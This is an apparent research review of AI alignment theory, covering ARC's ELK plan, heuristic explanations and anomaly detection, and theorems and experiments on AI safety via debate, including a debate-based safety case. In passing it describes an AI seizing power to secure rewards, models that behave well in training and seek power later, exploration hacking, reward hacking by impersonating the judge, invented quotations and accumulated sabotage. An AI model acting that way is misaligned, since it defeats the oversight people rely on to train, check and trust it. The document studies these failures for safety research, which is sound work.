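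Now suppose the two people use the key to encrypt the word "buy" or "sell". They compare the word's code with the key digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. If the key is 11, "buy" is 01 and "sell" is 10, then the encrypted form of "buy" is 10. An attacker who intercepts it can combine it in the same way with 01, the code for "buy", to get 11, and send that as a message in the key protocol. The reply is "yes", so the attacker learns both the word and the key. If the word had been "sell", the same steps would have produced 00 and the reply "no", which would have told the attacker that the word was "sell".

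Another example needs only two runs of the same protocol. A prover convinces a verifier that she knows a secret, without revealing it, and then sends him a puzzle that only she can solve. If he sends back the right solution, she reveals the secret. Otherwise, she solves a puzzle of his choice. A single run is harmless, because the verifier can't solve her puzzle or tell whether her solution to his is correct. But if he starts two runs at once, he can take her puzzle from the second run and submit it as his own in the first. She solves it, he sends her the solution in the second run, and she reveals the secret.

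In the last example, bidders submit sealed bids at an auction. A bidder commits to an amount x by publishing c = gˣhʳ, where g and h are public and r is a random number that hides x. A rival who doesn't know x can still publish c × g, which equals gˣ⁺¹hʳ. When the honest bidder reveals x and r, the rival reveals x + 1 and r, and wins by one. The commitment kept the bid secret and stopped the bidder from changing it, but nobody had required it to stop a rival from using it to make a related bid.

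All three protocols failed because their guarantees assumed that each ran alone, and the attacker used information from one run against another. Average-case reasoning was not the cause, since the guarantees covered every attacker with realistic computing power. Canetti explains that protocols meeting the basic definition of security remain secure when combined, as long as no two run at the same time, but that running just two at once can be enough to break that security.

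*Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) proposes a stronger definition. It compares a real protocol with an ideal version in which everyone privately hands their inputs to a perfectly trustworthy party, who returns the right outputs. The definition also includes an "environment", which stands for everything else going on, including other protocols and their attackers. The environment can exchange information with the attacker at any point. The protocol is secure if, for every attacker on the real protocol, there is an attacker on the ideal version such that no environment can tell the two situations apart, except with negligible probability.

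With this definition, Canetti proved a general composition theorem. Designers can write a large protocol as if trusted parties carried out its subtasks, then replace each of these parties with a secure protocol. The result will behave essentially as before, even with any number of other protocols running at the same time. However, the definition is much more demanding. Canetti notes that it brings far-reaching impossibility results that don't apply to the basic definition, and designers often have to assume some trusted set-up to get around them.

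This history complicates Christiano's comparison with early cryptography, because both of his examples later needed revision. According to Canetti, cryptographers had to strengthen semantic security for use in larger systems, and found that zero-knowledge, as originally defined, was not always preserved when protocols were combined. Similarly, an alignment method could be safe whatever its own model learns but fail when another AI system runs alongside it.

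### ARC's plan for the parts

ARC's 2021 report sketches how a solution to ELK could fit into a larger plan. Christiano and colleagues illustrate it with Cakey, an AI whose developers train it to make delicious cakes. People score each cake from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it seizes power and forces everyone to give it tens forever. The plan is to get the knowledge that Cakey would have acquired without training an AI that wants high scores for cakes:

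1. Search for instructions that would let people make cakes as delicious as Cakey's. The search uses imitative generalization, which had failed as an ELK strategy by itself, and the people have AI help from amplification.
2. The best instructions may be incomprehensible, such as a physics simulation to run. Use a solution to ELK to translate them into familiar concepts, such as whether people are alive.
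3. Write a procedure that these people could follow to score predicted futures, using both the instructions and the translation.
4. Train a model to predict their scores, and use it as the reward for a new AI.

ARC's narrow version of ELK covers only concrete questions with clear answers, so in step 3 people can't just ask the AI how good a future is. Instead, a person compares possible versions of themselves a day from now and picks one to trust with the decision. If the AI's plan leaves one version hungry and another fed, they will probably pick the fed one. ELK lets them check that these future people are as they appear. The chosen version picks a successor in the same way, and so on, until someone much wiser judges the original plan. The AI predicts all these choices, so nobody has to wait for them.

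### Specified and unspecified connections

ARC specified the ELK component most fully. A solution has to accept any network design, training score and training algorithm, and return a competitive model that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" is worse than another. The specification covers any model that training produces, so it has the right form to be combined with solutions to other components. But it doesn't fully meet Steinhardt's standard for a contract, because ARC can't check in general whether a model knows something.

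The connection between ELK and the scoring procedure is weaker. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips chooses a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. They never notice anything wrong, and narrow ELK isn't meant to detect manipulation this subtle. ARC tentatively suggests considering all the other advertisements the person might have seen. If they would have cared little about paperclips after nearly all of them, the scoring procedure should give little weight to the one version of them who wants to spend their life making paperclips.

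The scoring procedure requires the AI to say what would have happened if other people or AI systems had acted differently. Christiano and colleagues thought it fairly plausible that this would remain an open problem even after someone solved narrow ELK, so the procedure may need answers that the ELK component isn't guaranteed to give.

ARC also acknowledged that the chain of successors could go wrong if each person made a small error. It replied that ordinary life carries the same risk, since people's choices today always affect who they will be tomorrow. In the formula for accumulated error, the outcome depends on L. If each successor is wise enough to correct some earlier mistakes, L is below 1 and the total error stays small. If a slightly worse judge picks a successor who is worse still, L is above 1, and 100 days could be enough to ruin the result. ARC hoped each successor would be smarter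 than the last, but nobody has a way to estimate L, and ARC said its procedure was not meant to be fully precise.

The plan also leaves a gap after step 4. Even if people carried out every step perfectly, the new AI might behave well in training and then seek power once it was in use. Christiano and colleagues hoped a solution to ELK would help with this problem too. In both problems, two models do equally well in training, and developers need a way to favor the honest one. That is a reason to expect similar techniques to work, but it doesn't guarantee the new AI will be safe.

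### Alignment robustness and ELK

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a later overview, divides most of ARC's work between two problems, ELK and "alignment robustness". Alignment robustness means that an AI keeps trying to do what its operators want even on inputs unlike those in training. The term names the gap after step 4. A solution to ELK could improve the reward by drawing on what the model knows, and alignment robustness would keep the resulting AI from changing its behavior later.

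ARC hopes to solve both problems with heuristic explanations, which are mathematical accounts, short of proof, of why a network behaves as it does. For alignment robustness, it would use them to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output too rare to find by testing. For ELK, it would use them to look for signs that a reassuring report had an abnormal cause, such as someone tampering with the camera. The plan therefore depends less on combining independent solutions than the 2021 version did. If ARC can't find good enough explanations, it will lose its main approach to both problems.

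The overview shows these relationships in a diagram, where ARC uses an arrow to mean that solving one problem should help solve another. In some cases people would need to solve all the subproblems, and in others any one would be enough. An arrow is a much weaker claim than Canetti's theorem, which states exactly what designers can replace and what stays the same afterward.

One commenter argued that ARC had based a large plan on an assumption it had not defended, with only "somewhat vague associative arguments" to connect heuristic explanations to the goals they were meant to serve. He thought the explanations were worth studying but doubted that the whole plan should depend on them. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda since it had started work on heuristic explanations, and admitted that it could not fully rebut the central concern. It was comfortable defending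 a mathematical approach in general, but thought it had focused too much on specific properties that the explanations should have.

ARC also listed several unfinished pieces. Its method for measuring the quality of an explanation was still informal and missing many details, and it had to make sure that the search for an explanation didn't bias the estimate people would draw from it. The same difficulty arises when A picks the plan that B rates highest, because a search through many explanations may favor one whose errors happen to make the model look safe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* has since made the connection between explanations and estimates more definite by setting the goal of finding an algorithm that takes an explanation and returns an estimate of an average over the model's outputs.

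Researchers don't seem to have combined any two worst-case solutions to alignment problems. When ARC wrote its overview, it had solved neither ELK nor alignment robustness. The claim that such solutions would fit together therefore rests on general logic and on precedents from other fields. The cryptographic precedent suggests that researchers may have to revise their definitions first.

ARC has already used a simpler form of the idea to reject plans. It assumed that the AI assistants in its science proposal were perfectly honest, which let it look for a counterexample without first working out how to train such assistants or proving that the parts would work together. A plan that fails even under this assumption is unlikely to work with less honest assistants.

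## Scaling without new tests, and the example of debate

If a training method avoids egregious misalignment whatever the model learns, it should also avoid it in a model a thousand times larger, because the guarantee already covers that case. Developers would not have to redo their safety tests at each new size. This would help most when a model has learned to recognize the tests or fool the people who run them, since tests are least reliable then.

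In *My research methodology*, Christiano points out that machine learning relies largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well in practice, which makes it more plausible to him that alignment could do the same. But people learned that gradient descent scales by training larger networks and looking at the results, which weakens the precedent.

He has more modest expectations for his own approach. He expects no proof of safety and far more applied work than theory, and he wrote that experiments could still reveal unforeseen failures or places where real training differs from the theory. A method's overhead is one of several quantities he would want to measure. He said he would be thrilled if a method came to depend on a few clearly defined quantities, because researchers could then study how they change with scale. After returning to ARC in 2026, he added that its agenda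 aims to explain how to align systems "in the current paradigm". It does not guarantee that all future AI systems will be aligned, and even an aligned AI might fail to align the next AI it builds.

The claim is therefore that the method is safe at any model size if its assumptions hold. Making a model larger can make one of those assumptions false, so somebody has to examine the actual model to check whether they still hold.

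Debate comes with a theorem of this kind, unlike the methods in ARC's 2021 report. ARC thinks that even perfect debate would leave ELK unsolved. But theorists have worked on debate since 2018, and developers have now trained capable models with it, so it is a good test of how much checking a proof can make unnecessary.

### How a weak judge could check a strong debater

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question in front of a person who could not have worked it out alone. The person decides who won, and training rewards the winner. They hoped that each debater would expose the other's mistakes, so that honesty would become the best way to win.

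They supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. The judge corresponds to a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a single AI provides a solution, this judge can deal with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as sudoku. With two debaters, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

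Suppose Alice says that a computation of about a trillion steps ends in "yes", and Bob disagrees. Alice has to state exactly what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, at least one half of her account contains a mistake, and Bob picks a half that does. Alice then describes the memory at the midpoint of that half, Bob picks again, and after 40 rounds only one step is left for the judge to check.

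This works only if Bob knows which half to pick. If the computation is exponentially long, he might need exponentially long to find out, so the 2018 result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. "AI Safety via Debate", the paper containing that result, reports only a simple experiment with images and calls for extensive tests before anyone trusts debate between real models.

### An error that neither debater can find

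Bob may know that Alice is wrong without knowing where her argument fails. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 report, Barnes and Christiano call this the problem of obfuscated arguments and show how to construct such an argument.

Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement S that, as far as either debater can tell, is 50 percent likely to be true. She then claims that S is true and that S implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which, because that depends on whether S is true. Alice can divide each claim into two more in the same way, with new statements each time. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 claims, and only one of them is false. A judge who checks one at random will find the error about once in a thousand debates.

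Bob can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest Bob can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct, and the judge can't easily tell the two situations apart.

Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics problems before judges who found such problems hard. The debaters used several other tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to deal with them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. A rule called cross-examination addresses this by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate stood in for the copy.

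Irving and others had identified the problem of obfuscation several years before the experiments, pointing out that the best play in a debate might take too much computation. In the experiments, people arguing in ordinary language could often construct such situations, and the result was hard to distinguish from honest play. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying. However, when a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". So they had good evidence that people can build these arguments, but much weaker evidence that an equally competent expert would fail to find the flaws.

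They were pessimistic about scaling because they thought a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough, or robust enough, for a more or less random search to find a flaw. A robust argument stays correct unless it contains many flaws. They also believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. An expert can be rightly 90 percent confident because of long experience, yet unable to write down steps that would make a layperson equally confident.

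### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by making Alice write everything down. In its setting, a computation follows explicit instructions and sometimes consults human judgment, which is treated as a black box that answers questions but that nobody can look inside. The debaters predict the answers from what they have learned about people, while the judge asks real people.

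In the simplest version, Alice writes out all T steps of the computation, Bob names one step that he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Each debater needs time that grows like T log T, and the honest one wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. This result supports the scaling claim because the number of human judgments stays constant, so the computation can grow a millionfold without giving people more to check.

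People don't always agree with one another, or with themselves, so the main theorem allows human judgments to vary at random. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn, and the instructions exclude studies with clear flaws. Alice says that three quarters of human raters would find a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters and checks whether the proportion is close to three quarters.

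This version also assumes that if the chance of a "yes" changes by at most δ on every question in the computation, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than Kδ. The smaller K is, the less the conclusion depends on exact opinions. The number of human judgments grows like K², and in the worst case K can be as large as T, which would eliminate the saving.

Even when K stays constant, the fixed number of human judgments the protocol needs can be large. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge test whether Alice's probability is off by 1/600 or more, which takes about 20 million samples of human judgment. A proof doesn't need small constants, and Brown-Cohen and his co-authors used different ones when they checked this theorem in Lean, a program that verifies proofs mechanically. But a constant number of samples may still be impractical to collect, so Christiano's point about measuring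 the overhead applies here in full.

The check in Lean confirms that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that those assumptions hold in practice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an AI might reach conclusions for which no human-checkable argument of manageable length exists, that the debaters may not predict human judgments as accurately as the model requires, and that people make mistakes. Writing everything down also sacrifices the attraction of the 2018 proposal, which was that debaters could go straight to the disputed part. A programming AI, for example, would have to document how and why every piece of its code works.

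### Probabilities in place of objections

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brought back the division into subclaims but changed Bob's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then says whether Bob's estimate for the claim under discussion is too high or too low, and picks a subclaim on which to continue. She earns a reward if she is right about the direction. In the last round, Bob's estimate is compared with human judgment.

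Suppose one of the q subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob assigns each a 1/q probability of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q. If she hides the error again in the next round, he will be off by about 1/q². She gains almost nothing, because she can't point to a mistake in his numbers. A flaw that nobody can find therefore helps Bob instead of Alice, the reverse of the original game.

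A dishonest Bob could try the same thing against a correct argument by casting a little doubt on every subclaim. The protocol deals with this through a condition called stability. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε, however the errors are related.

For example, suppose we conclude that a drug works if most published studies support it, and two thirds do. At least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to change sides to overturn the majority, so the conclusion is stable with ρ = 4. But if an argument needs all q of its subclaims to be true, a single error makes it fail, and ρ = q. Alice's 1,024 claims about F are as unstable as an argument of that length can be, but unfortunately so is an honest proof with 1,024 necessary steps.

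The main theorem has two parts. If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim correctly, she can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where d is the depth of the debate. If Alice's strategy gives the right answer a fraction a of the time, Bob has a strategy that limits her average payoff to at most a/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η, for some small η. Alice therefore does best if she is nearly always right. If she has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects her even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

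Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount grows with 2³ᑫ and with 1/η². With q = 2, 2³ᑫ is only 64. With 99 studies, it has 90 digits, so Alice has to keep the number of subclaims small. The guaranteed payoff also shrinks quickly. If ρ = 4 and d = 10, it is about one four-millionth of the reward available in the last round, and training would have to detect a difference that small.

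Two features of this result weaken it as an example of worst-case reasoning. First, the guarantee against a dishonest Alice is an average over a distribution of questions, so she could lie on a few of them without violating it. It also doesn't cover questions from other distributions. Second, the proof in an earlier preprint was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. Three of the authors found the error, and the July 2026 version contains their corrected definition. Experiments were unlikely to reveal the error, and any safety argument that relied on the earlier proof would have depended on it.

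### A worst-case protocol and what it costs

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removed the first weakness. Its protocol handles the same stable arguments, but the guarantee holds for each individual question. Alice again divides her claim and says which subclaims are true. Bob can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors (in which case Alice loses at once) or pick a subclaim at random and continue with it. At the end, a person judges a single simple claim.

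In the drug example, if Alice is lying about the majority, at least a quarter of the studies that she counts as supporting the drug must not support it, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one of these even if he knows nothing about the studies. But if Alice says that 50 out of 99 support the drug, a single lie could change the conclusion, and Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive. For more complicated arguments, Bob solves a linear program to work out how often to pick each subclaim.

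Over d levels, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is at least 1/64, so about 190 debates give a 95 percent chance of catching a lying Alice at least once. By comparison, a three-level tree with 99 branches at each level has 970,299 claims at the bottom to check. The protocol also makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable. In the 2025 version, Bob's best strategy depended on Alice's.

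They also proved that nobody can do much better. If every step of an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgment roughly ρᵈ times to judge the argument reliably. With ρ = 4, d = 10 and a 5 percent chance of error, they need more than 940,000 consultations, although Bob could predict many of the answers instead of asking people. Each additional level multiplies the number by four. If more capable models need deeper arguments to justify what they know, oversight will require more consultations even if everything works.

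The limit applies to any protocol that treats human judgment as a black box. In other areas of complexity theory, researchers get much stronger results by looking inside the computation they are checking, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead shows how a judge can question a single AI, with no opponent, about computations that consult human judgment.

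All these theorems treat the human answer to a simple question as the truth. If people systematically get a certain kind of question wrong, the debater who agrees with them counts as honest in the model. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out a subtler problem: even when a debate contains nothing false and ends in the right verdict, a debater can choose which true facts the judge sees and how they are presented. This can affect the judge's other beliefs, which a theorem about the verdict does not cover.

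Computation may also not be the right thing to model. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage over people is likely to come less from computing power than from having learned facts about the universe that people haven't. Barnes and Christiano raised a similar worry in 2020, when they distinguished between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning and knowledge gained by seeing many examples. Debate is good at checking the first kind. If larger models differ from smaller ones mainly in the second kind, the theorems will still be true but will cover less of what matters.

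### From a theorem to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describe what one might look like if developers relied on debate. They wrote the sketch with prover-estimator debate in mind.

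In the sketch, an AI does research inside an AI company. It works for, say, 12 hours in a data center with no outside connection, then sends back something like a research paper. A version of the model trained as a checker then holds several debates about whether the paper contains untrue claims, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every debate. Afterward, the company resets the data center.

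The central evidence is an asymptotic guarantee, which means one that holds in the limit of enough training. It applies once the debaters reach an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy. Theory is supposed to show that the model is honest at that point. As Pfau, in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the same plan, explains, experiments then have to show that training has got there. The full argument makes four claims:

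| Claim | Main support | A serious gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | A proof that efficient models can play it, and evidence that training found it | A model might avoid strategies so that training can't reward them |
| At that equilibrium, the model is rarely wrong | A proof about the debate, and trials with human judges | People may make systematic mistakes |
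| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training on debates about the model's work | This comes too late if one error is disastrous |
| A few errors can't cause a catastrophe | Analysis of what the model could do from its data center | Small acts of sabotage might add up over many runs |

The first two claims rely heavily on proofs, while the others hardly do. Even the first claim depends on the model not holding back arguments during training, which nobody knows how to guarantee. A model that understands its training might avoid trying a good counterargument in order to keep it from people, which researchers call exploration hacking. The reward would then stop rising, as it does at an equilibrium, but the proof would not apply. Buhl and colleagues suggest several tests for this. For example, developers could freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Alice's reward hardly fell, that would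 be some evidence that she had not been holding back. Buhl and colleagues still call the lack of a robust guarantee a major gap.

The second claim compares debate with a hypothetical process in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument, which would take too much work to carry out. A theorem can show that debate reaches the same answers with less work, but only evidence about people can show that those answers would be true. One risk is that a debater uses the same word in different senses in different subclaims when each judge sees only one subclaim. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

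The fourth claim needs more than a low average error rate. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions and the model takes a bad one 0.1 percent of the time. A typical run might contain one bad action, or the model might behave perfectly in 999 runs and take only bad actions in the next. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much damage as it can, and they require that runs can't coordinate. They still need a limit on how errors cluster, which an average over many questions doesn't provide. The newer worst-case protocol helps with this, but it has the same gaps concerning people and training.

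Buhl and colleagues say their argument "is not strong with current techniques", and they restrict it to settings where a few errors are tolerable. For more dangerous uses, developers can't wait for continued training to correct a mistake, so they would need a guarantee that the model won't behave differently once deployed.

### What training with debate has shown

In early experiments, debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge could not see, but it helped less or not at all when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Most of these experiments measured whether debate helped a judge choose the right answer, and did not train capable models to win debates.

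In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that they left unchanged. The trained model played both Alice, who solved competition-style mathematics problems, and Bob, who critiqued her solutions. In the baseline, the judge decided whether Alice's answer was right from her solution alone. In the debate version, Bob wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a third version that rewarded correct answers directly.

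| Reward during training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate gained two percentage points, closing about 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. What happened afterward matters more. With the judge alone, Alice learned to exploit it, and her accuracy fell while her reward kept rising. About 30 percent of the way through training, some 90 percent of her solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or Bob. With debate, the judge remained about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and accuracy held up. That stability would be valuable on tasks where nobody knows the right answers, because developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

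The result depended on a word limit, which has no counterpart in the theory. In preliminary runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased toward length. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that training with debate will probably produce a critic that hacks the judge unless developers restrict the players. They describe work by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, that trained debaters similarly on easier problems and found that Alice's accuracy rose, but Bob learned to win with spurious objections.

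In another test, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This judge was easier to exploit, and Bob began inventing quotations. Letting Alice reply to Bob restored her accuracy almost to its level with the normal judge and no reply. This modestly supports scaling, because an extra round partly made up for a wider gap between judge and debaters. But when the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, he learned only slowly, even though he could learn to recognize correct solutions himself. The theorems assume that the judge correctly answers a simple question at the end of a debate, so they don't cover a judge that is hard to convince of the truth.

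They also looked for signs of an equilibrium by matching each player against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. After about 40 percent of training, neither player seemed to be improving. The safety case needs this kind of evidence, but the same result could also appear if training had stalled at a lesser equilibrium or if a model were holding back.

Other results concern who criticizes and who judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines debate as a source of training rewards without training the debaters. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The same paper cites earlier experiments with four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given difference in skill. But in all four, oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system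 grew stronger.

Nearly all these judges were AI models standing in for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that people and AI models can respond differently to debate. It accounts for what judges believed beforehand, so that existing knowledge isn't mistaken for an effect of debating. The result is encouraging for debate with human judges, but large-scale training needs far more verdicts than people can give. Buhl and colleagues' own plan uses a simulated human judge.

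### What developers would have to check again

Developers who have used debate successfully on one model could skip some checks when they train a much larger one. They wouldn't have to list and test dishonest debating strategies, because the theorems, under their assumptions, cover every strategy Alice could use. If she can write out her whole argument and K stays the same, they wouldn't need more human judgments just because the computation is longer. They also wouldn't need to search for more than modest efficiency improvements among protocols that treat human judgment as a black box. Experiments could not have justified skipping these checks, because no number of failed attacks shows that every attack will fail.

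Other checks remain, but theory has made them much more specific. Whether debate can handle harder questions becomes a question about the values of ρ and d in the larger model's arguments. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob calculates ρ during the debate, so an unstable argument can't go undetected. Developers would still have to find out how many useful questions have stable arguments at all. Kenton and colleagues' debates had no subclaims, so they provide no estimate. The test of whether training succeeded is more definite too. In the 2025 theorem, Alice's average payoff falls below a known threshold if she can't find stable arguments that she is able to answer, so developers could use her payoff to judge whether training had succeeded, provided that Bob was playing well. Such measures are close to what Christiano hoped for in 2021.

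Theory has done very little to remove the need for new tests of the judges and the training process. A judge that resisted one debater may give in to a stronger one, and the decline in the four oversight games suggests that this is normal. A larger model may also be better at holding back during training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases for concentrating on a justification written after the system is built. In industries with long experience of dangerous machinery, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Debate seems to need safety cases that are used in the same way. A 150-word limit kept one critic from overwhelming one judge, but developers will have to train the next critic to learn whether that limit is still short enough.

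## ARC's results from 2021 to 2025 against its forecasts

ARC published several forecasts of its own success, some with deadlines. In *My research methodology*, Christiano estimated his chances of success without setting a deadline. In December 2021, he and his colleagues added three forecasts about ELK.

| Forecast in 2021 | Deadline | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story | None | ARC had not found one |
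| About 50% chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case | None | Nobody had solved it or shown that it can't be solved |
| 25% chance of major progress that changes ARC's picture of ELK | End of 2022 | The picture changed, but it is debatable whether the progress was major |
| Optimism about significant progress toward a solution or a clear sense of why ELK is hard | End of 2022 | ARC had a new plan, but it was far from a solution and could not say clearly why the problem was hard |

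The forecasts without deadlines can't be scored, but four years without a solution should lower confidence in them somewhat. Suppose someone agreed that ELK had a 50 percent chance of being solvable, and thought ARC had a 40 percent chance of solving it by the end of 2025 if it was. The chance that it was solvable but still unsolved would then be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the chance that it was unsolvable would be 0.5. After seeing no solution, this person should lower their estimate that ELK is solvable from 50 percent to 0.3/0.8, or about 38 percent.

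ARC's dated forecasts reflected how well its work seemed to be going. At first, ARC thought the core of ELK was finding any training score that favors an honest reporter over a human simulator. By the time it published the report, it thought several of its techniques could deal with the simplest version of the human simulator counterexample. It was no longer sure there was any fundamental difficulty, as opposed to many technical ones, and it expected rapid incremental progress. It also predicted that if it got stuck, it would be in a very different state than in 2021.

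This last prediction came true. ARC spent much of 2022 on what it means to explain a model's behavior, a question the report had barely covered. I wouldn't say that put a solution in sight, but it did change the picture. A 25 percent forecast should fail three times out of four, so a miss doesn't count against Christiano.

### Estimates that fall short of proof

One idea in the 2021 report was to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent. An honest reporter's answers are consistent because they describe one real world, whereas a dishonest reporter has to make its answers consistent. ARC expected this idea to run into old philosophical problems, but it became the basis of the new plan.

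To use the idea, ARC needed a kind of explanation weaker than proof. If a predictor simulates the physics of a room, nobody can expect to prove that a diamond in the room now will probably still be there in a second, but there should still be some account of why the simulation behaves that way. ARC calls such an account a heuristic argument. As a starting point, *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, ARC's 2022 paper, proposed treating two quantities as independent when there is no known connection between them, and revising the estimate when somebody points one out.

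Suppose a network raises an alarm only when two internal signals are both on. The first is on for 3 percent of inputs and the second for 2 percent. From these figures alone, one can prove only that the alarm sounds on between 0 and 2 percent of inputs. The presumption of independence gives a definite estimate of 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006, or 6 inputs in 10,000. If somebody then notices that both signals depend on the same earlier calculation, and that the second is on in half the cases where the first is, the estimate rises to 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015, 25 times the first estimate.

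Mathematicians routinely use heuristic arguments, but they rely on judgment to decide which connections matter. Proofs have long had a formal language, but nobody had created one for heuristic arguments. ARC wanted to create one, along with an algorithm that could turn these arguments into estimates.

### Checking for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes how ARC wanted to use explanations. ARC would start with many cases in which the cameras show the diamond and the diamond is really there, and explain why the predictor expects to see a diamond in these cases. It would then check whether the same explanation applies to each new case.

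The explanation might be that the cameras pick up light from an arrangement of atoms that stays the same from one frame to the next. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same but the explanation fails, because the atoms have changed. It would fail even if the fake were identical down to the last atom. Normally the arrangement lasts because small disturbances can't break it up, but the swap is a huge disturbance that happens to leave an identical arrangement behind. ARC suggests that if a robber could keep the diamond on camera for the normal reason, that might as well count as not stealing it.

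A function f gives a number for each input, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and E[f] is its average over the trusted cases. For a new input x*, the task is to find how much of the difference f(x*) − E[f] comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among the trusted cases. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for strange inputs, which the model may handle normally, and can miss ordinary-looking inputs that the model handles abnormally.

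ARC proposed a test in the Game of Life. Two sensors are 50 cells apart along a diagonal. In every training example where the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first, a small moving pattern called a glider traveled from one to the other. In a new example, two separate gliders hit the sensors with the same timing. The sensor readings are the same, and the method has to identify that their cause is different.

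This version of the problem no longer requires a reporter that answers questions. A solution might also detect an AI that behaves well in training and acts against people later. ARC hoped that such an AI's answers would vary because of its beliefs about the world during training, and because of its strategy later.

The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the end of 2022, divides the plan into three steps: defining explanations, finding them for real models, and checking whether a particular case fits one. ARC expected significant progress on the definition and the checking within six months. It had no simple reason to think finding explanations was feasible, and called that step the natural candidate for the main technical risk.

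ARC tentatively argued that finding an explanation would add little to the computation needed for training, because if the explanation needs no more parameters than the model, a computer could search for both at once. This isn't quite right, because an explanation can need more information than the model. The rules of the Game of Life fit into perhaps 200 bits, while a regularity in it might depend on a pattern of 250 cells. But such a pattern matters only if it occurs often enough, so a search that used as much computation as the simulation should also find it.

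If no such search works, the problem may be more fundamental than ELK. Even with perfect labels showing which plans were safe and which tampered with the cameras, training might not produce a model that could tell them apart. In that case the predictor would, in an important sense, not know the difference, so it would be wrong to talk about getting it to report what it knows. ARC had neither a strong argument that this can't happen nor a convincing example in which it does.

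The six-month forecast was the least accurate. ARC did not publish a sequel to its work on the presumption of independence until 2024. In 2025, a former ARC researcher wrote that ARC had nothing close to a working algorithm for the checking step.

### Failures too rare to find by testing

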